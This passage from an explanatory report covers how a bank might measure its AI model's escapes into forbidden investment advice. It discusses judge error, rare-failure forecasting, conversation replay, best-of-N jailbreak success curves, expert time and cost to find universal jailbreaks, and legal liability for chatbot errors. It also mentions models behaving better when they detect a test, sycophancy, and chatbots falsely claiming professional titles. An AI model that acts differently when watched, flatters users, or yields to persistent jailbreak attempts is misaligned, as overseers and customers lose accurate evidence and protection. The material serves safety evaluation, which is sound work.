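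*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than guessing. The bank's denominator, 0.89, is large enough, but its numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so the result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 98.8%, the corrected rate would be zero; if it were 99.2%, the rate would be 0.45%, or 90 escapes a month. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 permitted answers that people had already labelled.

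Having people read the 120 flagged answers and throw out the false alarms would take far less work. It would also make the clean test usable. A judge with 99% specificity would raise about 12 false alarms in 1,200 answers, so without a human check even a perfect assistant would almost never get a clean result.

Escapes that the judge misses are harder to deal with because nobody reads them. In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for investment advice at the asset manager BlackRock. They generated conversations of five or ten turns and asked a language model whether each conversation as a whole contained advice. Some conversations escalated step by step towards a recommendation, while others spread the advice over several harmless-looking replies.

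| Conversation | Sensitivity, instructions only | Sensitivity, with similar labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating advice, 5 turns | 92% | 92% |
| Escalating advice, 10 turns | 75% | 83% |
| Scattered advice, 5 turns | 54% | 83% |
| Scattered advice, 10 turns | 42% | 84% |

A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of advice it has to find. If people confirm 20 escapes among the flagged answers and the judge catches 90% of all escapes, the true total is about 22. If it catches only 42%, the total is about 48, and the escape rate is 0.48% instead of 0.22%. The judge's wrong verdicts also often had high confidence, so the bank cannot rely on sending only the uncertain cases to a person.

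The low figures may exaggerate the problem because a model rather than a lawyer supplied the reference labels. In one example of scattered advice from Li and colleagues, the assistant explains credit risk, yields and diversification in general terms, all of which the bank's rule would probably permit. Some of the judge's apparent misses may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what counts as advice. Still, adding examples improves the judge's results considerably and takes little effort.

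### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting can measure escapes that occur once in 400 advice-seeking conversations, but not the rare ones that could do the most damage, such as telling a pensioner to put everything into a single stock. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that estimates the risk of these rare escapes from queries that have not yet produced one.

It relies on each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 5,000 tries will look safe in a normal test, but with enough sampling, or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly, researchers can distinguish it from one that fails once in a billion. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger:

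1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in service.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods. The line implies that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor.

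Suppose the bank finds that one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a disastrous recommendation, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between those two points, −log₁₀ *p* falls from 3 to 2, which is a factor of two-thirds. If each further tenfold step reduces it by the same factor, it falls to 1.33 and then 0.89, so one question in 10,000 should have at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance. The forecast for the riskiest of a year's 240,000 questions is about 17%. The bank would therefore have good reason to expect a disastrous recommendation even if it had never seen one in testing.

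Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these misuse cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

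The average error across those sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors matter less than their size suggests, but the bank should treat a forecast as a warning and not as a measurement. Most of the experiments tracked the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. The bank would need the probability of any bad recommendation that gets past the filter, and would have to sample many answers to estimate it.

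The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool and did not study what happens when they differ. If share prices crashed, frightened customers would ask questions that rarely appear in a sample from a calm month, and the extended line would not cover those questions.

Researchers have since built on the idea. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful questions to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for the bank. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise estimates of individual rare events, which could be inputs to the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*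 (2026) describes a way to train AI agents so that a small test better predicts their worst failures.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic questions is to reuse ones from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI did this with 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next answer, and used another model to check that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model was released, they ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

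Across the GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied, when a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. Across three releases, the predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for one of them, GPT-5.4, was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and estimate that without these differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

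For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay, because many rates hardly changed. The replay was more useful when rates did change.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models can't easily distinguish them from real use. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When the researchers asked a model to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of conventional tests but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, about the same as for real traffic.

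Replay suits the bank when it changes models. The engineers could take last month's 20,000 advice-seeking conversations, have the new model answer them, and pass its answers through the filter. If the true escape rate is 0.25%, they should find about 50 escapes, give or take 14. They could also use permitted questions in the same batch to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks information.

Replay changes only one answer and keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it can miss advice that the new model would build up over several turns. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but they were not looking for investment advice scattered across those turns. They also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

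Before its first launch, the bank has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But few of those users were talking to a bank. Transcripts of customers chatting with the bank's staff would be closer, though people may ask a machine things they would not ask an employee. A small pilot with real customers would provide better questions, and staff could check each answer before the customer sees it.

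## Measuring what a determined user can obtain

A pilot with ordinary customers says little about someone who has decided to get a stock tip out of the assistant and keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One person can make that many with a short script.

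The *adversarial escape rate* is how often someone deliberately trying to obtain restricted advice succeeds within a stated number of attempts or amount of effort. The rate can't be interpreted without that limit, because the bank could report that the same assistant fails 0.1% or 63% of the time, depending on how many attempts it counted.

The judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way, so people have to confirm any reported success, as they do in the test of ordinary use.

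### Requests that differ in difficulty

The probability *p* varies between requests. An assistant asked to compare two of the bank's funds might stray into forbidden advice once in 50 attempts, yet almost never tell a pensioner to put everything into one stock. Suppose the average across all forbidden requests is 0.1%. If every request has that probability, a persistent user who tries each one 1,000 times will succeed with about 63% of them. If one request in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, she will succeed with only 0.1%, however many times she tries. A test that tries each request once cannot distinguish the two cases.

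Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each request has its own success probability θ, drawn from that distribution. The chance that all *N* attempts at a request fail is (1 − θ)^*N*, and averaging this over the distribution gives, for large *N*,

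share of requests obtained within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The fraction in brackets sets the level of the curve, and α sets how fast it rises. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests for which every attempt has failed by 10^α. A small α means many requests are close to impossible, so the curve rises slowly.

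Testers can use this to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. They make *n* attempts at each request, estimate α from the number of successes per request, and calculate

share within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − share within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

Suppose the bank's testers obtain answers to 40% of their forbidden requests within 100 attempts per request, and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts per request is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%.

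Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which calculates 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* from each request's observed success rate *p* and the number of attempts *N*, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request failed 100 times, the simpler method predicts that it will never succeed, although it might have succeeded on the 300th attempt. Its forecasts were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

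The test can be small. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose to 2.9 points. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case it predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of the requests, and the true number was 484.

The bank should still be careful with such forecasts. Both models are old, and within 1,000 attempts the attacks succeeded on at least 72% of the requests in every combination, so the experiment provides little evidence about a well-defended system, where success is rare. The fitted α also applies only to the set of requests, attack method, model and judge used to fit it. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. The ranking of two filters might also reverse as attempts increase, so the bank should compare them at the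 number of attempts it is worried about.

### Does the curve hold?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that success follows a power law, a curve of the form *N*^(−α) with a fixed α. In Biroli's model, the success probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution contains fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution, so as attempts increase, the remaining requests succeed faster and faster and the exponent gradually rises.

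The difference becomes large only after many attempts. In an invented example, the median request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a request one standard deviation easier succeeds about seven times as often. The right-hand column extends a power law fitted to the first two figures.

| Attempts per request | Requests still resisting, log-normal model | Requests still resisting, power law |
|---|---|---|
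| 100 | 77% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 12% |

Biroli tested the forecasting model on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and it extrapolated successfully from at most 100 attempts to 10,000. Feng and colleagues' results fit this objection, since nine of their 12 forecasts were slightly too low. A bank that extrapolates by a factor of ten can probably use either forecasting model. If it extrapolates by a factor of 100, the power law may make the assistant look safer than it is.

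Other researchers have reported that success eventually shifts from a power law to a faster, exponential trend. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once only the hardest request in a set is left, the chance that it still fails shrinks exponentially, as (1 − *p*)^*N*, but a larger set would have contained harder requests.

Most of Biroli's experiments required access to the model's internals, which a bank's customer does not have. Both curves also assume that earlier attempts do not affect later ones, so a person who learns from the refusals can do better than either curve predicts.

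Another objection is that success rates depend on how researchers count a success. A *jailbreak* is a method or prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and researchers usually count one as successful after a single verdict of "harmful" from an automatic judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, tested four attack methods on five open models. When they required ten such verdicts out of ten, the success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

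The cause was the judge. Ten verdicts gave the same rate as one when the judge's temperature was zero, but at a temperature of 1, one attack's success rate dropped from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. Some test sets were also tiny. In a set of ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

Requiring ten successes is a reasonable test of whether a jailbreak is reliable, but someone who wants one stock tip needs only one success. The bank should therefore keep counting single successes if a person has confirmed them. It should also run the judge at temperature zero so its verdicts are repeatable.

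### Attempts, hours and discoveries

Developers and testers state robustness in several units, and no general formula converts one into another.

| Unit | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success within *N* attempts | How likely is a persistent user to get a particular answer? | The user's skill, and what she learns from refusals |
| Expert hours to a first success | How much skilled work does it take to break the safeguards? | How many people have the skill, and how often one gets lucky early |
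| Discoveries per thousand attempts | How quickly will more testing turn up weaknesses to fix? | How many people will use each weakness once it is known |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that allow a set number of attempts, *n*. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the filters it adds in production.

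OpenAI also publishes simple refusal rates, which are easy to confuse with this measure. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be well below that, because some requests are much harder than others, or above it if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

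The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. It has found one for every system it has tested. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI reports that its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the longer one required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

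Its more recent published figure, from spring 2026, is six hours for a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Each of these times is a single observation, so it is less precise than it looks. If success were equally likely in every hour of work, one observed time of seven hours would give a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about two hours to more than 250. Even if the average were seven hours, an expert would have a 13% chance of succeeding in the first hour. An hour of expert work can also include many attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team sending a model thousands of automated prompts.

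The bank cannot use these figures, because they come from the subjects that developers defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. AISI suggests that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful answers. Investment has many legitimate uses, and developers have little reason to block advice about it. Buying a more capable model may not help either. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the improvements to the effort that companies put into safeguards. The bank should expect an expert to get past the model's safeguards in minutes unless its own filter works well.

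The number of discoveries per thousand attempts is more useful to the people repairing the system. In Anthropic's test of its final weapons filter, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The next attacker's odds may be far better than that, because whoever finds a method can publish it, and others may then succeed on their first attempt. The rate also depends on the testers' skill. Beginners will find fewer vulnerabilities than experts, so the system will look stronger when beginners test it.

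The difficulty of jailbreaking a model can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a figure of $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume that the attacker makes little effort. For some models, an expert's guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

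Developers sometimes also report how much effort they put into finding jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. That figure doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find.

### What an attacker adds to the expected loss

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss when some users are attackers:

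expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by adversaries × their chance of success × smallest loss from a success.

Multiplying the first two terms gives the share of all uses in which an adversary succeeds, and each of those uses causes at least the stated loss. The bound assumes that no other use has a negative loss, so the other uses cannot reduce the total. The bound does not depend on the filter's average error.

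Suppose that, on top of its million ordinary conversations, the bank's assistant has 100 a month in which somebody makes a determined effort to extract advice. As in the testers' trial, 40% succeed, and each success costs at least £500 in staff time and compensation. The expected loss per conversation is then at least

0.0001 × 0.4 × £500 = £0.02,

or £20,000 a month. These 100 conversations produce 40 escapes, nearly as many as the 50 among the 20,000 ordinary conversations that invite advice. If the bank eliminated every ordinary escape, the £20,000 would remain.

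Amer and colleagues treat all three quantities as assumptions, and the bank will find the share of adversaries the hardest to estimate. That share can also change suddenly, for instance if someone posts a working method online. Testing can estimate the chance of success, but only for attackers like the testers. Amer and colleagues point out that one adversary's failure does not prove that the filter blocks everything it should.

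### Attackers and worried customers

Weapons information could cause so much harm, mostly to other people, that attackers matter even if they are a tiny share of users. Bad investment advice mainly harms the person who receives it, and that person has little reason to spend an evening extracting it from a bank's model when a general-purpose chatbot may answer the same question at once. People who attack the bank's model are more likely to want advice that carries the bank's name. A journalist might want an embarrassing screenshot, or an investor might want grounds for a complaint after her shares have fallen.

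A user who deliberately defeats the safeguards arguably bears more of the responsibility for what follows, because she knows that the bank does not want to give the advice. According to Amer and colleagues, guardrails do not relieve users, researchers, developers or policymakers of responsibility. The bank is still responsible for fixing a weakness it knows about, especially one that ordinary customers could run into by accident.

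Legal advice complicates the argument because it can burden people who never used the chatbot. In the Nippon Life case, Dela Torre allegedly used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, and an opponent has to deal with such filings whether or not they have merit. The alleged conduct also doesn't require an attack on the safeguards, because a person who believes her lawyer has misled her may simply keep asking.

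The bank will have determined customers too. The 61-year-old with £40,000 might ask whether to invest it, receive general information, and ask again, "But what would you do?" She might mention her late husband's pension, say that she cannot sleep, and try ten different wordings. If each reply had an independent 0.25% chance of containing advice, the chance that at least one of ten replies would contain it would be about 2.5%. Among 500 such customers, about 12 would receive advice, compared with one or two if each had asked only once.

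The replies in a conversation are not independent, so an estimate that treats them as independent could be too high or too low. Earlier refusals may make later ones more likely, while a customer's phrasing may lead the model to agree. In April 2026 AISI reported that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are, meaning how far they tell people what they want to hear. A customer who writes "I'm sure moving it all into shares is sensible" may, without trying to manipulate the model, get a different reply from one who asks whether it is.

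Her persistence does not make her more responsible for the outcome the way an attacker's does. She may well be more vulnerable than the average customer, and if the assistant recommends a fund after nine careful answers, she may take the recommendation more seriously because the assistant seemed so reluctant to give it. A recommendation given to her could cause a larger loss than one given to an attacker.

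The number of attempts is therefore a poor way to tell ordinary customers from attackers, and the bank would do better to look at the purpose of the messages. A customer who repeats her question, adds facts about her life or pleads for an answer is using the assistant normally. The bank should classify a conversation as adversarial only if the messages make little sense except as an effort to defeat the safeguards. When reviewers disagree about a transcript, the bank should treat the user as an ordinary customer, since otherwise it could lower its reported escape rate by calling difficult customers attackers.

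Some of the bank's testers should try to break the assistant by any means they like, within a stated number of hours. Others should stay in character as customers and press their question up to, say, 20 times. If the tester playing the 61-year-old gets a recommendation on her fifteenth try, it counts against the limit for ordinary customers.

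## What the law demands: a ban, reasonable care or managed risk

The bank now has one escape rate for ordinary customers and another for people who try to defeat the safeguards. How much either figure would help in a legal dispute depends on what the law requires. Suppose the filter performs as the engineers hope, with 50 escapes a month among ordinary customers, or 600 a year.

Under a ban that makes the bank liable for every violation, each of the 600 escapes could lead to a claim. A lower rate would mean fewer claims, and perhaps smaller penalties, but would not be a defence to any of them. Under negligence law, the bank would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and that failure had caused a loss, so the rate and the tests behind it would be evidence in its favour. A law may instead require a company to manage risk. Lawmakers who choose this approach expect some risk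 to remain, and the company has to justify how much.

| Legal standard | What the parties argue about | What 50 escapes a month amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for every violation | Whether the answer was forbidden | Up to 50 violations, however good the safeguards |
| Negligence | Whether the bank took reasonable care, and whether a lapse caused the loss | A risk to weigh against the cost of better safeguards |
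| Duty to manage risk | Whether the bank found and reduced the risk, and can justify the rest | A residual risk that may or may not be acceptable |

One answer can fall under several legal standards. In Britain, a private customer who loses money because a firm broke certain FCA rules can sue under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 without proving negligence, although some of those rules only require the firm to take reasonable steps. The customer could also sue for negligence over the same answer.

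The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second filter would cost the bank £30,000 a month and stop 40 of the 50 escapes. If an escape costs the customer £500 on average, the filter would prevent £20,000 of losses a month, and the bank could reasonably do without it. At £2,000 per escape it would prevent £80,000, and a court would want to know why the bank had not installed it.

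Courts rarely do this calculation literally, and British judges weigh similar factors without the formula. But the formula does show that the bank needs to estimate how much harm an escape causes, as well as the escape rate. A company that has measured neither will find it hard to show that it considered the risk, although the customer's lawyers can also use records of such measurements.

### New York's attempt to ban "substantive" advice

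New York Senate Bill 7263, which Senator Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, shows how lawmakers might write a ban. The original text (New York State Senate, *New York Senate Bill S07263*, 2025) makes a chatbot's "proprietor" responsible. A proprietor is any person, business, institution or government body that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to the proprietor. If the bank licenses its model from a developer, the bank is the proprietor.

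Under the bill, the proprietor must not permit the chatbot to give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice of a profession if a person gave it. The professions include law, medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and architecture, but not investment advice. The bank's assistant could therefore recommend a fund without violating the bill, but it might violate it by telling a customer how to contest a will.

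Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages, and could also recover legal costs if the violation was wilful. The proprietor would have to tell users that they were talking to a chatbot, but this alone would not remove liability. The ban applies to the response whether or not the user knows that software wrote it.

This text does not settle what "permit" means, and a company sued under it would probably argue about the word. It might say that it had not permitted an answer that its instructions prohibited and its filter should have blocked. If a court agreed, a low escape rate would become evidence for the defence, but if the court took "permit" to mean "fail to prevent", the rate would be irrelevant.

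The sponsors of the New York bill want professional advice to come only from licensed people. *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that their memo cites warnings from the American Psychological Association. The association told a federal regulator that chatbots that pose as therapists and are programmed to reinforce what users think could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. A licensing rule is a natural response to that danger, since human therapists need a licence before they see their first patient, however few mistakes they make.

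Perkins Coie objects that three of the bill's central terms are unclear: "substantive", the "practice" of a profession, and "proprietor" when separate companies build, adapt and operate a chatbot. The firm expects proprietors to respond by restricting or abandoning chatbots that provide legal or health information. A New York State Bar Association committee supports the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but shares some of these concerns. It warns that covering so many professions at once, including land surveying and interior design, could make compliance uncertain and discourage legitimate uses. It recommends starting with the professions that most directly affect health, safety or constitutional rights.

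The objection to "substantive" is weaker than it first appears, because the bill forbids a substantive response only if a person who gave it would be practising without a licence. An unlicensed person may generally explain what probate is, and the courts have decided many cases on where practice begins. But those cases concern people, and a chatbot moves from explaining probate to discussing a particular will within one conversation when the user asks. To be certain of complying, a company would have to block explanations of probate too.

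Legislators rewrote the bill on 26 May 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), drops the word "substantive" and the private right to sue, and replaces "proprietor" with "operator". An operator must not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a member of a listed profession in a way that would be illegal for a person. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. The operator is not liable if a user caused the impersonation by intentionally circumventing the operator's terms of service or safeguards.

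These changes make the bill much narrower. An assistant that explained how to contest a will, without presenting itself as a lawyer, would probably comply. But the changes also create a new difficulty for companies that measure their failures. The bill presumes that every operator knows a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession. It leaves open whether an operator "knowingly permits" the next case if it keeps running a chatbot after tests have shown that it occasionally poses as a lawyer. The attorney general could argue that it does, and the operator could reply that it knows only how often this happens and has tried to reduce it.

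A daily penalty also reduces the reward for a lower rate. Suppose a chatbot impersonates a lawyer 50 times a month, at random times, and a court counts every day with at least one case as a day of violation. The chance that a given day has one is

1 − e^(−50/30) ≈ 81%,

or about 296 days a year, for a maximum penalty of $4.4 million. If the company cuts the number of cases to five a month, about 56 days a year will still have one, and the maximum falls to $840,000. Ten times fewer violations reduce the maximum penalty only about fivefold.

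The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it back to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The Assembly's version had reached its third reading four days earlier. If the bill does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in 2026, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

New York has enacted a law banning companion chatbots from having any of a dozen "unsafe" features when they interact with anyone under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October and that it takes effect on 1 January. The attorney general can sue developers for damages and ask a court to shut the chatbot down.

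### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have enacted laws about AI in mental-health care. The laws ban different things, so a single bad answer matters more under some than under others.

| Law | What it forbids | Would one stray answer violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Offering or providing therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Possibly, if the answer amounts to therapy |
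| Nevada, 2025 | Offering an AI system specifically programmed to provide professional mental-health care, or claiming that a system can provide it | Probably not, if the company built the system for another purpose |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental-health professional | Only if the answer makes such a claim |

Illinois comes closest to banning a kind of answer outright. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. But the law exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so a company could dispute whether the law covers a comforting reply from a general-purpose chatbot.

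Nevada's penalty is higher, at up to $15,000 per violation, but its main ban depends on what the company programmed the system to do. A low escape rate would therefore be useful evidence. If a bank's assistant discouraged talk about depression and gave counselling once in 100,000 conversations, it would be hard to argue that the bank had programmed it to provide care.

Tennessee's ban is easiest to obey in a company's own advertising, because people write the advertisements and lawyers can check them. The chatbot's statements about itself are harder to control. If the chatbot tells a distressed user "I am a licensed therapist", a court may have to decide whether the company has made that claim. A German court has faced a similar question about a clinic's chatbot.

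### What happened to a zero-tolerance rule for food

American food law has had an absolute ban since 1958, when Congress adopted the Delaney Clause. The clause prohibits any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar rule for colourings in 1960.

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to allow dyes whose risk it considered trivial. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion people over a lifetime. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the law's clause on colourings allowed no exception, however small the risk.

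The clause also applied to pesticide residues in processed food. This became harder to sustain as laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, because food that had once appeared free of a pesticide no longer did. In 1996 Congress removed pesticides from the clause and required instead a "reasonable certainty" that the residues would do no harm. Regulators could then set a permitted level.

The original approach still applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for Red No. 3 in food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, which was enough under the clause. The agency said that the dye acted through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and that it had no evidence of the same effect in people.

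A strict ban on a dye can work because a manufacturer can leave the dye out. A bank could do the equivalent by using an assistant that only repeats approved sentences. Advice from a language model is more like a pesticide residue, because careful work reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, and better measurement keeps detecting more. The comparison is rough, since tiny traces of a chemical may be harmless, while a rare piece of bad advice can cost a customer her savings.

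### What courts have made of chatbots' mistakes

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot applied the standard of reasonable care. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not give such discounts after purchase and refused to pay.

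Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

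Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had given the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was or how often it was wrong. The law did not require perfection, so evidence of thorough testing might have changed the outcome. But a tribunal might still have expected more care over a short, fixed discount policy, which the airline could have supplied as approved text.

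In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany made a stricter ruling in a case about a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot booked appointments and answered questions. According to the law firm MME (2026), the chatbot described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. A consumer association sued under the Unfair Competition Act. The clinic argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the court treated the chatbot as part of the clinic's organisation. According to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, an account by the law firm CMS, the false answers were the clinic's own unlawful commercial practice, apparently even if the clinic had given the chatbot only correct data.

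The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the ruling consistent with the Canadian one. The two decisions do agree on who is responsible, since both refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, but they differ on whether taking care protects the company. Under the German act, a court can order a company to stop a misleading practice without finding it at fault, so a low error rate would not have prevented the order. Shutting the chatbot down did not prevent it either, because the clinic had not signed a binding promise to stop.

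The order also creates its own absolute prohibition. German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for breaking such an order, but only if the company was at fault. If the clinic switched on a new chatbot and it repeated the false title, the clinic's tests and filters would then be relevant to whether it was at fault. The clinic could greatly reduce the danger by having ordinary software answer every question about the doctors' qualifications, or by blocking the exact titles.

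Other courts in 2026 considered companies that run their own models. In Munich, a court granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely accused the publisher of subscription scams. The court held Google directly liable, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. A Hamburg court ruled similarly on the chatbot Grok, which had falsely claimed that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In the United States, a court refused in July to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, but that decision only allows the case to continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend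 Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

All these disputes concern false statements. Advice that gets past the controls can be accurate and still break the rule, as when the bank's assistant recommends a fund that suits the customer. The rulings suggest that the bank would be responsible for the recommendation as its own, but they do not decide whether giving it was unlawful.

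### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

Nippon Life's suit over Graciela Dela Torre's court filings comes closer to that question, because much of it would remain even if ChatGPT's legal advice had been good. In its complaint, filed in Chicago in March, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement agreement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

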